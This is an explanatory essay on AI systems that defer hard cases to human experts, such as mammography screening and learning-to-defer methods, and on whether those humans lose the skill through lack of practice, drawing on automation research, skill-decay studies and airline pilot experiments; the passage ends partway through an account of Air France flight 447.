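# Does AI deferral to humans still work once the humans have lost the skill?

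## What AI deferral is and why it might stop working

In AI deferral, an AI system decides some cases and hands the rest to a person. Researchers have tested it on medical diagnosis, image labelling and hate speech detection. In each area, they reason that the AI is reliable on some cases and weak on others, so a human expert should take the ones it handles badly. That expert is the system's fallback, meaning whoever or whatever acts when the AI does not. But the AI also takes away some of the work through which people in these jobs build and keep their skills. People have worried for more than forty years that automation weakens the skills of the humans it relies on as a fallback.

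In the Dutch breast cancer screening programme, for example, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Sarah Verboom of Radboud University Medical Center and her colleagues designed a system that estimates the probability of malignancy for each scan and how uncertain that probability is. When the uncertainty is low, the AI decides alone whether the woman gets a normal result or a recall for further tests, depending on which side of a threshold the probability falls. When the uncertainty is high, two radiologists read the scan as before. The team chose its thresholds on half of 41,469 past examinations and tested the system on the other half. According to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), the AI decided 38% of the examinations. The AI and radiologists together found 6.6 cancers per thousand examinations,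 compared with 6.7 under ordinary double reading, and recalled women at almost the same rate.

That 38% is the system's coverage, the share of cases the AI decides by itself. The other 62% are the deferred cases. Deferred cases are usually harder than average, and these were harder at least for the AI. Its score for telling cancers from healthy scans, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, was 0.87 on the uncertain examinations and 0.96 on the certain ones. The detection rate of 6.6 per thousand measures joint performance, which is how well the AI and the people do together over all cases. Unaided performance is how well a person does the task without AI help.

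The examinations date from 2003 to 2018, and the radiologists whose readings were used for the human part of the result read every scan, easy and hard. A radiologist who has spent five years reading only the uncertain 62% has had different practice, and a test on old records cannot include her. A more recent Spanish trial, described in AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, followed 31,301 women screened between 2022 and 2024. The AI cleared the low-risk scans, and radiologists read the rest with AI support. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that the AI labelled 19,917 examinations normal with no human reading, and that radiologists' readings fell by 63.6%. For comparison, though, the trial also ran standard double reading on the same examinations, so human readers were still seeing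 the easy scans.

### Deferral and the arrangements near it

An AI system abstains when it declines to answer a case, regardless of who or what handles it next. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) traces the idea to work by Chow in 1957. Research on what happens after the system declines came much later, with a 2018 paper by Madras and colleagues that named the field "learning to defer". A system needs only an estimate of its own reliability to abstain well, but to defer well it also needs an estimate of the person's, because the best rule hands over a case when the person is at least as likely as the AI to be right. The Dutch system defers its uncertain cases to radiologists, but like a system that only abstains, its rule uses only the AI's uncertainty and not the radiologists' reliability.

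In a takeover, a person resumes control of a running process from a machine. The standard example is the pilot who has to fly when the autopilot disconnects. The pilot must work out what the aircraft is doing while already flying it, whereas a radiologist can wait before reading a mammogram.

With approval, an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks with some independence) proposes an action and waits for a person to say yes. That person judges an answer that already exists, whereas the radiologist with a deferred scan has to produce one. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) want agents to obtain explicit confirmation before any irreversible or high-consequence action. They also warn that overseers who are asked too often may slip into "heuristic approval", saying yes without real engagement.

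A fifth arrangement, in which the AI advises on every case, is not deferral, though it is often mistaken for it. *Should I stay or should I show?* (Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a deferral system, which assigns each case to the model or to the human, from a system that only supplies information and leaves every decision to the human. Advice commonly takes two forms, which *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) calls AI-first and human-first. In the AI-first form, the person sees the recommendation and then accepts or rejects it, while in the human-first form the person must make a provisional decision before seeing any recommendation.

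The difference matters because the arrangements take away different kinds of practice. With advice, the person sees as many cases as before but may think less about each one, though the human-first form should preserve most of that thinking. With deferral, the person no longer sees some cases, mostly those that are easy for the AI, and works through the rest without seeing an AI answer. Evidence from one arrangement therefore does not automatically apply to the other. The colonoscopy findings, for example, concern doctors who had worked with an AI polyp detector running during the examination. Real systems also mix the two types. The Spanish radiologists got fewer scans and had AI support on the ones they did read.

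AI deferral to humans is easy to confuse with deference *to* AI, which philosophers write about and in which a person adopts the machine's judgement. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) is about this reverse case, but it discusses the same danger, that experts who rely on the AI lose the ability to check it.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic statement of the worry is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which deals mainly with industrial process plants and takes some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge describes a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable, wants to eliminate the role, and automates everything he knows how to automate. The operator is left with "an arbitrary collection of tasks" that the designer could not automate, whether or not people do them well. The main ones are checking that the automatic system is working and stepping in when it is not.

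The trouble is greatest when a person has to take over. By then something has probably gone wrong with the process, and it will need unusual actions. Bainbridge argues that the operator should at this point be more skilled and less loaded than average. Automation leaves him less skilled, because he has had little recent practice, and more loaded, because clumsy control makes extra work. He has to wait for feedback after each action, correct his own errors, and guess whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from his own misjudgement.

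Monitoring is no easier, since vigilance studies had already shown that even highly motivated people can keep effective visual attention for only about half an hour on a source where very little happens. And if the engineers installed a computer because it decides better than the operator, it is hard to see what standard the operator could use to check its decisions. Bainbridge therefore concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the largest investment in training.

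Her operators can be unready in three separate ways, for which there are now separate names.

Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of practice. In Bainbridge's example, an experienced plant operator brings the output to a new level smoothly, with as few actions as possible, while a novice makes it swing above and below the target. After a long period of only monitoring the plant, the experienced operator may control it like a novice.

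Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because the AI did the work from the start. *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (Natali, Marconi and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "upskilling inhibition" for a very similar problem. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a second-year resident who hands in an AI-written clinical note, "flawless" in structure and detail, and then struggles to explain the reasoning behind it. Bainbridge observed that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. If she was right, an automated system can look sound for as long as those operators still staff it.

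A person supervising automation is out of the loop when they have lost track of what it is currently doing, however skilled they are. Bainbridge mentions manual operators who came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. They were competent but needed time to catch up. An operator called to an automated plant by an alarm also needs that time but may not have it.

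Half an hour with the instruments can bring a skilled operator up to date on what the plant is doing, but it won't help one who has forgotten how to run the plant or never knew how.

Bainbridge was writing about takeover, and only part of her argument applies to the deferral of single cases. A radiologist who opens a deferred mammogram has no moving process to catch up with, so being out of the loop is much less of a problem. Loss of skill is still a problem, though it depends partly on how often cases are deferred. Bainbridge allows that operators get plenty of experience through normal work if alarms go off throughout the day. A screening system that defers 62% of its cases is closer to that situation than to a plant where the alarm sounds twice a year.

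Tomašev and colleagues apply her argument to AI agents, for which the rare alarm may be the better comparison. As agents take over routine work, people step in only for complex edge cases and critical failures. They remain accountable for the results but lack the hands-on experience to fix problems. The paper adds that juniors in many fields learn by repeating narrow tasks, which are the tasks organisations are most likely to give to agents first.

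### The argument in four premises

In general form, the case against relying on deferral over the long run is this:

1. Deferral helps only if the person does better than the AI on the deferred cases, or adds a protection that the AI cannot.
2. Deferral reduces the person's practice.
3. Less practice lowers the skill that deferral relies on.
4. The system neither notices the loss nor corrects it.

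So the benefit of deferral shrinks with time, and it can become a harm.

The word "can" is needed because the four premises establish the direction of change but not its speed or size. Deferral reduces accuracy only when the person's accuracy on deferred cases falls below the break-even accuracy, the level at which deferring does as well as letting the AI decide. Someone who starts far above that level can lose a good deal of skill and still be worth asking. One could therefore accept all four premises and still expect deferral to keep working throughout a person's career.

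Each premise can also fail. The first can fail because a person who is no more accurate than the AI may still add something. For instance, somebody has to answer for the decision, and Verboom notes that most women prefer at least one radiologist to read their mammogram. If deferral is valuable for reasons like these, a decline in the human's accuracy reduces that value less. How much less is debatable, because a radiologist who can no longer read the scan offers little real assurance. Tomašev and colleagues use Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for the degenerate case, in which an organisation includes a human expert merely to absorb the liability.

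Premise 2 fails if people get their practice elsewhere, or if they learn more from the remaining cases than from the ones the AI took over. A radiologist with fewer easy scans has more time for difficult ones. But in the Dutch data, the examinations that the AI decided alone contained about as many cancers per thousand (9.8) as the ones it deferred (8.6), so radiologists would see fewer clear cancers as well as fewer clear normal results.

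Skills also differ in how well they last without practice, which leaves premise 3 open to challenge. *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (2026) gathers evidence on both sides. How well airline pilots fly by hand depends far more on recent hand-flying than on total experience. Abacus experts, by contrast, keep a mental version of the instrument and can use a tool almost constantly without losing the skill. In medicine, Natali and colleagues argue that AI does not erode skill uniformly, and that systematic evidence on how, when and for whom it does so is lacking. The skill people lose may also be one that the deferred cases never required.

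Whether the fourth premise holds depends on how the deferral rule is designed. A fixed rule is set once and does not respond to changes in the human, while a tracking rule updates its estimate of how reliable the human is. Mou and colleagues find that most work on learning to defer assumes an expert of constant reliability, and *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) criticises existing methods for treating human experts as "static oracles". Both papers propose rules that respond to a changing expert, although they mainly address fatigue over a shift or a working week, which rest can repair. An organisation could also make premise 4 false without a new algorithm, by regularly testing its radiologists on scans whose answers it already knows and acting on the scores.

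## When handing a case to a human helps

The rule that a system should defer when the person is at least as likely as the AI to be right is less obvious than it may sound. The first theory of when a machine should decline to answer did not include a person, and the Dutch screening system still works in much the same way.

### Chow's rule

Chow worked on pattern recognition machines that could reject an input instead of classifying it, first in 1957 and then in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer, and a fixed amount c for a rejection. If the machine's best answer has probability p of being right, the penalty is 1 − p on average for answering and c for rejecting. The machine should therefore answer when p is above 1 − c and reject the input otherwise. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive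 Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, where the machine answers whenever its best label has more than an 80% chance of being right, whether that chance is 88% or 96%.

Chow also showed how to calculate the error rate from the rejection rate. Suppose an engineer lowers the threshold from 80% to 79%, and the machine answers ten more cases in every thousand. Each of those cases has about a one in five chance of being wrong, so the change adds about two errors. The engineer can add up these increases over all thresholds to get the total error rate without checking any answers.

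All this assumes that the machine's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. In *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, Doku (2026) proves that raising the confidence threshold never lowers accuracy on the cases the machine answers if and only if no band of less confident cases is more accurate than the cases above it. This condition can fail when the world changes. Doku tested film recommendations on data split by date, using the number of past ratings as the confidence score. That score broke the condition as often as random abstention did, because a system can have many outdated ratings.

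Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, identify ambiguity and novelty as two reasons a model can be unsure. A case is ambiguous if the model cannot recover the right answer from the input, because the model is too simple or the input contains too little information. A case is novel if it is unlike anything in the training data. Chow's rule treats ambiguous and novel cases alike if the model's confidence is the same, but a human may not be equally good at both. If a scan does not show whether a lump is malignant, a radiologist looking at the same scan can do no better than the AI, unless she can also look up the patient's history or order another test.

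Chow's rule does not mention the person who receives the rejected cases, but the penalty for rejecting a case, c, depends on how accurate that person is assumed to be. Ignoring the person's time, c should equal their chance of getting the case wrong. Setting c at 0.2 is then right for someone who is correct 80% of the time on easy and hard cases alike, and who stays that accurate. If their accuracy falls to 70% and c stays the same, the AI will still hand them cases that it would have gotten right 75% of the time.

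### From abstaining to deferring

In *Predict Responsibly* (2017, formally published in 2018), Madras, Pitassi and Zemel replaced the constant c with the person's error on each case. They proved that Chow's kind of rejection is the special case of learning to defer in which the person has the same loss on every case.

Their example is a model that detects melanoma. The model is inaccurate on melanomas that lack the usual dark pigment, so it passes possible cases to a doctor, who can run more tests. But if the doctor is even worse at these melanomas than the model, the model should answer despite its uncertainty. For illnesses the doctor knows well, the model should defer more often than its own uncertainty would suggest.

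Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, gave the problem the form that most later work uses. Their system has two parts. A classifier h takes an input x, such as a scan, and gives a label h(x). A rejector r takes the same input and gives 0 or 1. If it gives 0, the classifier's label stands. If it gives 1, the case goes to the person, whose answer is m. With y for the correct label, the loss on one case is:

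loss = 1{r(x) = 0 and h(x) ≠ y} + 1{r(x) = 1 and m ≠ y}

Here 1{…} equals 1 if the condition in the braces is true and 0 otherwise. The loss is therefore 1 when the final answer is wrong, whether the AI or the human gave it, and 0 when it is right. Its average over all cases is the error rate of the whole system, which is one minus the joint accuracy.

To make that average as small as possible, one can take each input separately. If the classifier answers, it should choose the most probable label, and its chance of being right is the probability of that label. If the person answers, the chance of being right is the probability that m = y, given x. The optimal rule compares the two:

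defer when P(m = y | x) ≥ max P(y = k | x), taking the maximum over all labels k

The rule has no fixed confidence threshold. An AI that is 60% sure should keep a case that the person would get right half the time, and an AI that is 90% sure should hand over one that the person would get right 95% of the time.

When the AI and the person are equally likely to be right, this version gives the case to the person. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) states the rule for several experts and gives ties to the AI. Giving ties to the person provides more practice without reducing accuracy.

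Under this rule, the person can beat even a perfect classifier, because the classifier's only input is x. Madras and colleagues assume that the human has information the model lacks, such as the results of the doctor's extra tests. If a doctor is better than the AI because she can examine the patient, lack of practice at reading scans may barely reduce her advantage, though she still needs the skill to interpret what she finds. If she is better only because she reads scans well, her whole advantage depends on keeping that skill.

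### Learning the rule from past answers

Nobody knows these probabilities in advance, so the system has to learn them from data. The loss above is hard to train on because it jumps between 0 and 1. A small adjustment to the model usually changes no decisions, so the loss stays the same and can't be used to find which adjustments would help. Researchers therefore train on a surrogate loss, a smooth substitute that leads to the same decisions.

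Mozannar and Sontag build theirs by adding "defer" to the list of possible labels. The network divides a total share of 1 among all the options, and the system chooses the one with the largest share. If q is the share that an option gets, the surrogate loss on a training case is:

−log q(correct label) − 1{m = y} · log q(defer)

The first term falls as the correct label's share grows. The second term applies only when the human answered that case correctly, and it falls as the share for "defer" grows. On cases the human got wrong, a larger share for "defer" brings no benefit and takes share away from the correct label.

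With enough data and a flexible enough network, the shares become proportional to the probabilities that the optimal rule compares. Suppose that, on some kind of case, the AI's best label has a 70% chance of being right and the human has an 85% chance. The label probabilities sum to 1 and the human's chance adds 0.85, so each number is divided by 1.85. The best label gets a share of 38% and "defer" gets 46%, so the system defers. Montreuil and colleagues point out that this division causes trouble when there are several experts, because each added expert shrinks all the other shares, even if that expert is a duplicate. They propose estimating the AI's chance and each expert's chance separately.

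The surrogate needs the value of m for its training cases, so someone has to collect human answers as well as correct labels. Mozannar and Sontag tested the method with a limited supply of human answers, using small images in ten categories, such as cats and horses. Fifty crowdworkers had labelled each of 10,000 images, and another 50,000 had no human answers. Mozannar and Sontag trained a model on half of the 10,000 images to predict when an average annotator would be wrong, then used its predictions for the images without human answers.

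The resulting system classified 52% of the test images itself and was right on 99.2% of them. Joint accuracy was 96.3%, compared with 95.2% for the simulated average annotator alone. These figures imply that the annotator was right on about 93% of the deferred images, two points below the annotator's overall accuracy. The deferred images were therefore harder for people too, so a person's average accuracy over all cases would overestimate their accuracy on the cases they are given. A simpler method, which trained the AI without regard to the human and then compared the confidence of the two, reached 95.1%, no better than the annotator alone.

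Training the AI to complement the human can help because a model with limited capacity need not learn the cases the human will take. In 200 simulations with very simple models, this approach beat the simpler method by 6.4 percentage points on average. But it also makes the system more dependent on the person. An AI specialised in this way may be worse at the deferred cases than one trained to handle everything, making it a weaker substitute if the person's skill declines.

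### The unchanging human

The optimal rule compares the model's chance of being right with the person's. It allows for a person who changes, because the comparison could be made afresh every day. The training method, however, assumes that the person stays the same. It treats all the human answers as samples from one fixed distribution, learns P(m = y | x) from them, and keeps using that estimate. Madras and colleagues state this assumption openly when they describe the human decision-maker as "a fixed, unknown black-box".

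Mou and colleagues change the mathematics only slightly. They write the person's chance of being right as P_t(m_t = y | x), where t is time, and leave the rest of the rule as it was. But it is hard to know that chance at time t.

Several other 2026 papers identify the assumption that human performance stays fixed as a limitation. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) says that existing formulations rely on assumptions that "rarely hold in practice", and notes that clinicians work in shifts and may become less accurate as they tire. *Towards Robust Human–AI Decision-Making via Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, 2026), a summary of a doctoral thesis, criticises most approaches for ignoring changes in data and expert behaviour over time. None of these papers measures a loss of skill over years, but short-term changes can be large. Mou and colleagues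 cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning.

Slow deskilling also makes the source of the training answers a problem. A developer has to collect them before the system goes into use, often from people who still handle the whole range of cases. Those people may not be the ones who later take the deferred cases. Madras and colleagues suggest that data from many decision-makers, perhaps gathered by crowdsourcing, could replace data from the particular person who will take those cases. The system could then hand a case to a radiologist in her fifth year of reading only uncertain scans, based on answers that other radiologists gave while they were still reading the full range.

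### Break-even accuracy

How much skill can a person lose before deferral stops helping? Suppose a system handles 1,000 cases. The AI decides 800 of them and gets 97% right, or 776. It defers the other 200 to a person. The AI would have gotten 70% of those right, or 140, so if it had decided every case, it would have gotten 916 right, or 91.6%.

If the person is right on 85% of the deferred cases, that adds 170 correct answers to the 776, so joint accuracy is 94.6%. If the person's accuracy on those cases falls to 75%, joint accuracy is 92.6%, and deferral still gains ten correct answers in a thousand. At 70%, joint accuracy is 91.6%, the same as the AI alone, and below 70% deferring makes the results worse.

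The break-even accuracy is therefore 70%, the AI's accuracy on the deferred cases. The AI's 97% accuracy on the other 800 cases does not affect it, because the AI decides those cases whether or not it defers the rest. A person who is right on 75% of the deferred cases still helps. Comparing that 75% with the AI's 97% is a mistake because the two figures cover different cases. Comparing the person's accuracy over all cases with the AI's 70% is wrong for the same reason.

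Whether deferral helps also depends on how accurate the AI would be on the deferred cases. Suppose the developer updates the AI so that it would be right on 80% of the same 200 cases, but the system still defers them. The AI alone would now get 936 of the 1,000 cases right. The person is still right on 75% of the deferred cases, and joint accuracy is still 92.6%, but deferral now loses ten correct answers per thousand cases instead of gaining ten.

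| Human accuracy on the 200 deferred cases | Joint accuracy | Effect of deferring if the AI would get 70% of them right | Effect of deferring if the AI would get 80% of them right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 94.6% | +3.0 points | +1.0 point |
| 75% | 92.6% | +1.0 point | −1.0 point |
| 70% | 91.6% | 0 | −2.0 points |

A human fallback can become harmful without any deskilling, because the AI has improved. If the person also loses skill, their accuracy falls while the break-even rises. Chow's rule would correct for part of this, because an improved AI with accurate confidence scores would be above the threshold more often and so would keep more cases. The rule would not adjust for a decline in the person's accuracy.

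Some systems leave much more room for human skill to decline. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) describes a model that sorts wildlife camera images from the Serengeti by whether they contain animals. It deferred 1,297 of about 150,000 test images. The model was right on 97.8% of the images it kept but only 57.7% of those it deferred, so a person could be only a little better than chance on the deferred images and still improve on the model. But deferral also removes nearly all of the person's practice, since the paper estimates that people would review about 1,000 images a month instead of 109,000.

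The wildlife case also shows how joint accuracy can hide a decline in the person's accuracy. In the 1,000-case example, the person decides a fifth of the cases, so a ten-point fall in their accuracy lowers joint accuracy by two points. If the person decided only one case in a hundred, the same fall would lower it by a tenth of a point.

A break-even figure for a whole batch of cases can also be misleading, because the optimal rule applies to each case separately. Suppose the 200 deferred cases consist of two groups of 100. The person is right 95% of the time on the first group and 55% on the second, while the AI is right 60% of the time on the first and 80% on the second. The person averages 75% overall and the AI 70%, so deferring every case gives 150 correct answers, compared with 140 for deferring none. But deferring only the first group would give 175. The second group is like the unpigmented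 melanomas in the earlier example of the doctor. A person who loses skill unevenly could become less accurate than the AI on one group of cases while staying above the break-even on average.

If the developers trained the AI to leave some cases to a human, comparing the human with the AI's present accuracy is also incomplete, because an AI trained to handle every case might have done better on those cases. Suppose the all-case AI would be right on 96% of the 800 cases and 80% of the 200, or 928 in total. The specialised AI and a person who is right 85% of the time get 946 right, so dividing the work helps. With the person at 75%, they get 926 right, slightly fewer than the all-case AI, even though the person is still five points above the break-even.

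### What accuracy leaves out

The example counts every error equally and ignores the person's time. Counting that time raises the accuracy the person needs for deferral to help. If each request counts as a twentieth of an error, the person has to be right 75% of the time instead of 70%. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) shows the effect in data from 159 radiologists and 324 chest X-rays. For each X-ray, a policy chose between the AI alone, a radiologist alone and a radiologist with AI help. With no weight on human time, choosing case by case improved the diagnostic score, which runs from 0 to 1, by about 0.025 over using the single best option throughout. As the weight on human time increased, the best policy became using the AI alone for every X-ray.

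A hospital may also have a fixed number of radiologists, which limits how many cases the AI can defer. Charusaie and Samadi (2024), in *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems*, add this kind of limit to the optimal rule by capping the share of cases the system may defer. The AI then has to keep some cases that the person would handle better. The framework also allows different loss functions for the AI's errors and the human's, and limits on particular kinds of error.

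The kind of error can matter more than the number of errors. Suppose 30 of the 200 deferred patients have a disease. The AI would miss the disease in 12 of them and raise 48 false alarms, so it would be right 70% of the time. The doctor would miss 4 and raise 66 false alarms, so she would be right only 65% of the time, which is below the break-even. But if a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the AI's errors are as bad as 168 false alarms and hers are as bad as 106, so deferring to her is clearly better.

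Now suppose that with less practice she comes to miss 20 patients and raise 50 false alarms. She still makes 70 errors, so her accuracy is unchanged, but the cost has risen from 106 to 250. An organisation that tracked only her accuracy would not notice the increase.

People can also make different errors simply because the AI has declined to answer. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports an experiment in which clinicians judged patient cases with AI predictions for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The system could withhold 28 of the 135 predictions, of which only about 10% were correct. Withholding them reduced the harm from automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice, but also led to more false negatives. Because the clinicians made every decision, the experiment tested advice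 more than deferral. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that a person's performance on ordinary unaided cases predicts their performance when they are told the AI was unsure.

Joint accuracy also doesn't show who bears the errors. Mozannar and Sontag simulated a system that flags offensive tweets, with a human moderator who was equally accurate on tweets in African-American English and on other tweets. The AI alone had a false positive rate 0.226 higher for tweets in African-American English than for other tweets, while the moderator's gap was 0.03. When the system decided whether to defer by comparing the AI's confidence with the moderator's, the gap grew to 0.449, about twice that of the AI alone.

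If an organisation defers to a person for reasons other than accuracy, such as having someone who can stop the system, a drop in that person's accuracy from 71% to 69% has no special significance.

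## Pilots and drivers who take control after long automation

An organisation can use the break-even accuracy to work out how much skill loss it can tolerate in a fallback, but not how long that loss will take. The timing depends on premise 3, that less practice lowers the skill deferral relies on. The oldest evidence for this premise comes from people, many of them pilots, who learned to operate a machine, went without practice, and then had to operate it again. Since about 2015, researchers have also run many takeover experiments with drivers of partly automated cars.

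### How fast unused skills fade

*Procedural skill retention and decay* (Tatel and Ackerman, 2025) gives the broadest estimate, combining 1,344 results from 457 reports. Each result compares people's performance after learning a procedure with their performance after a period without using it. Performance fell by about 0.08 standard deviations per month of disuse when measured by accuracy, and by about 0.06 when measured by speed or a mixture of the two. People lost half of their training gains after roughly 6.5 months for accuracy, 13 months for speed and 11 months for mixed measures.

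At a rate of 0.08 standard deviations a month, performance falls by about half a standard deviation after 6.5 months without using the skill. If scores follow a bell curve, someone who ranked 50th out of 100 people at the end of training would then perform about as well as the person who had ranked 70th.

In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, the person was right on 85% of the deferred cases, and the break-even accuracy was 70%. Suppose training had raised this person's accuracy from 65% to 85%. Losing half of that gain over six and a half months without practice would leave 75%, so deferral would still help. If the loss continued at the same pace, accuracy would fall to 70% after nearly ten months. However, people may not forget at a constant rate, and most people who receive deferred cases get at least some practice from them. Tatel and Ackerman list occasional chances to perform the task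 among the factors that may change the rate of decay.

Tatel and Ackerman's estimate also covers only skills that involve movement, and reading a mammogram involves hardly any. An earlier, smaller meta-analysis, of 189 results from 53 articles, found that people lost more on cognitive tasks than on physical ones. A radiologist who stopped reading scans might therefore lose accuracy faster than Tatel and Ackerman's average. On the other hand, their figures measure retention of newly learned skills, and a radiologist may have practised hers for twenty years. Their meta-analysis gives a reasonable idea of the timescale, months to a year or so, but no one should use it to predict when people in a particular job will lose their skill.

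Aviation researchers have long distinguished between physical and cognitive skills. In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer published an experiment in which two groups learned to fly by instruments in a simulator, one with twice as much training as the other. After four months without practice, both groups could still control the aircraft, and the declines in some measures of control were too small to matter in operation. They had lost much more of the procedures, the sequences of separate steps that a flight requires.

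Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, conclude from that experiment that pilots who have thoroughly learned the "hand-eye" skills of scanning instruments and moving the controls need to practise them only occasionally. Cognitive skills, such as remembering which steps remain, picturing where the aircraft is and recognising that something is abnormal, need frequent practice however well the pilot first learned them.

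### What airline pilots keep and what they lose

The pilots of 1971 stopped flying altogether. A modern airline pilot flies hundreds of hours a year, but the automation does much of the work while the pilot supervises. Someone who works beside an AI every day is in a situation closer to the modern pilot's. Casner and colleagues wanted to know what happens to pilots' manual skills when they fly with this much automation.

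Sixteen working Boeing 747-400 pilots each flew into Memphis in a full 747 simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center. They had flown almost 18,000 hours on average, including 623 in the past year, but most had never used the Memphis airport. A second pilot sat alongside and carried out routine tasks on request, but gave no advice and did not point out problems.

To test hand-eye skills, the experimenters varied how much of the flying the automation did. With everything on, the autopilot followed a programmed route. With the autopilot off, the pilots moved the controls themselves, guided by the flight director, a display that shows which way to steer. In the hardest condition, the flight director was off too, and the pilots worked from the basic instruments. All 16 pilots had trained extensively in this kind of flying early in their careers, but only two said they ever practised it now.

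The pilots still flew fairly well by hand. Using basic instruments during the arrival, they went off course on 1 of 48 assignments, missed the altitude by more than 300 feet on 5 of 48, and missed the speed by more than 10 knots on 7 of 48. With the autopilot on, the figures were 0, 1 and 4, and the difference was not statistically significant. The pilots did worst during the missed approach, the busy climb that follows an abandoned landing, where they missed 12 of 32 speed assignments in one of the two hand-flown conditions and 2 of 32 in the other.

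Casner and colleagues then took away the flight management computer, which stores the whole route and guides the aircraft from one waypoint to the next. The pilots had to navigate by radio beacons on the ground. All of them had learned this, but none of them ever practised it. Only one of the 16 completed the arrival, approach and missed approach without a significant error.

| Task | Significant errors |
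|---|---|
| *Flying the arrival from basic instruments* | |
| Holding the course | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Holding the altitude | 5 of 48 (10%) |
| Holding the speed | 7 of 48 (15%) |
| *Navigating without the flight computer* | |
| Tuning the radio beacon | 1 of 16 (6%) |
| Flying to the beacon | 1 of 16 (6%) |
| Descending to or holding the assigned altitude | 5 of 32 (16%) |
| Staying above the minimum altitude on approach | 3 of 16 (19%) |
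| Setting the final approach course | 4 of 16 (25%) |
| Flying the published heading after a missed approach | 6 of 16 (38%) |
| Finding the point at which to abandon the landing | 7 of 16 (44%) |

The pilots remembered how to work the equipment, since 15 of them tuned the beacon correctly. But they did badly at keeping track of where they were and what came next. Four read an altitude aloud from the chart and then failed to descend to it.

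In the third test, the experimenters secretly disabled the system that warns crews about failed instruments, then made instruments fail. The pilots nearly always remarked that something was wrong, but they were worse at working out what. When an altimeter lagged behind the true altitude, 11 of the 16 pilots compared it with the other altimeters in the cockpit, and 12 flew off their assigned altitude. When a heading indicator was skewed, only 9 diagnosed the problem.

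In the last failure, a blockage made every airspeed reading wrong. All but one pilot followed the false reading until the control column shook, which warns that the aircraft is close to a stall, in which the wings no longer produce enough lift. Half of the pilots set off this warning no more than twice, and the other half set it off between 4 and 13 times. Pilots who had practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's regular training did no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may cover a few familiar failures and give little help with unfamiliar ones.

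About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the task at hand, the flight more generally, or something unrelated. Their thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20% of the time with the autopilot on and 7% of the time when they flew from basic instruments. This mind-wandering correlated with navigation errors (0.56) and with the number of stall warnings in the airspeed failure (0.76), but not significantly with hand-flying errors.

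Casner and colleagues' explanation is that supervising can maintain cognitive skills if the pilot follows along, checking each step the computer takes. Pilots whose minds drift lose that practice even in the cockpit. The explanation is plausible, but a correlation among 16 pilots cannot establish it. A less attentive pilot would also have more stray thoughts and make more errors, even without any loss of skill. The study shows a large gap between two sets of skills in the same people, but nobody tested these pilots before they began to fly automated aircraft, so we can only infer that the weaker set was once stronger.

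The evidence that pilots largely keep their hand-flying skills is also open to dispute. *Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a manual approach using basic instruments, and concluded that automation does erode fine-motor flying skills. The two results are compatible. Casner and colleagues counted an error only when a pilot strayed beyond a fairly wide tolerance, so a pilot could become noticeably less precise without making an error they counted. They themselves call the remaining deficiency "rustiness". They tested 16 pilots, so they could also have missed a moderate effect.

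The 623 hours may be the most important number for deferral. These pilots flew more than eleven hours a week on average, but that did little for the skills they left to the automation, so time on the job is a poor measure of practice. The Dutch radiologists in the earlier example would be better placed, because they have to read the whole of a deferred scan themselves. But the skills that suffered in the cockpit were cognitive, and so is most of the work people do on deferred cases.

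Casner and colleagues add that their favourable finding on hand-eye skills depends on pilots having mastered those skills before relying on automation. A generation that trains with less manual flying might not have the same skill to fall back on.

### Lost skill and lost awareness

When a takeover goes badly, the person may have lacked the skill or may have lost track of what the automation was doing. An organisation needs to know which, because more practice helps only with lost skill and a better alarm only with lost awareness. Accident reports seldom establish which of the two was the problem, and the crash of Air France flight 447 is an example.

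On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 was cruising over the Atlantic on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, the readings became inconsistent, and the autopilot disconnected. The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up sharply. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute, lost speed, and within about a minute was outside its safe flight limits. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. The aircraft fell into the sea, and all 228 people on board died.

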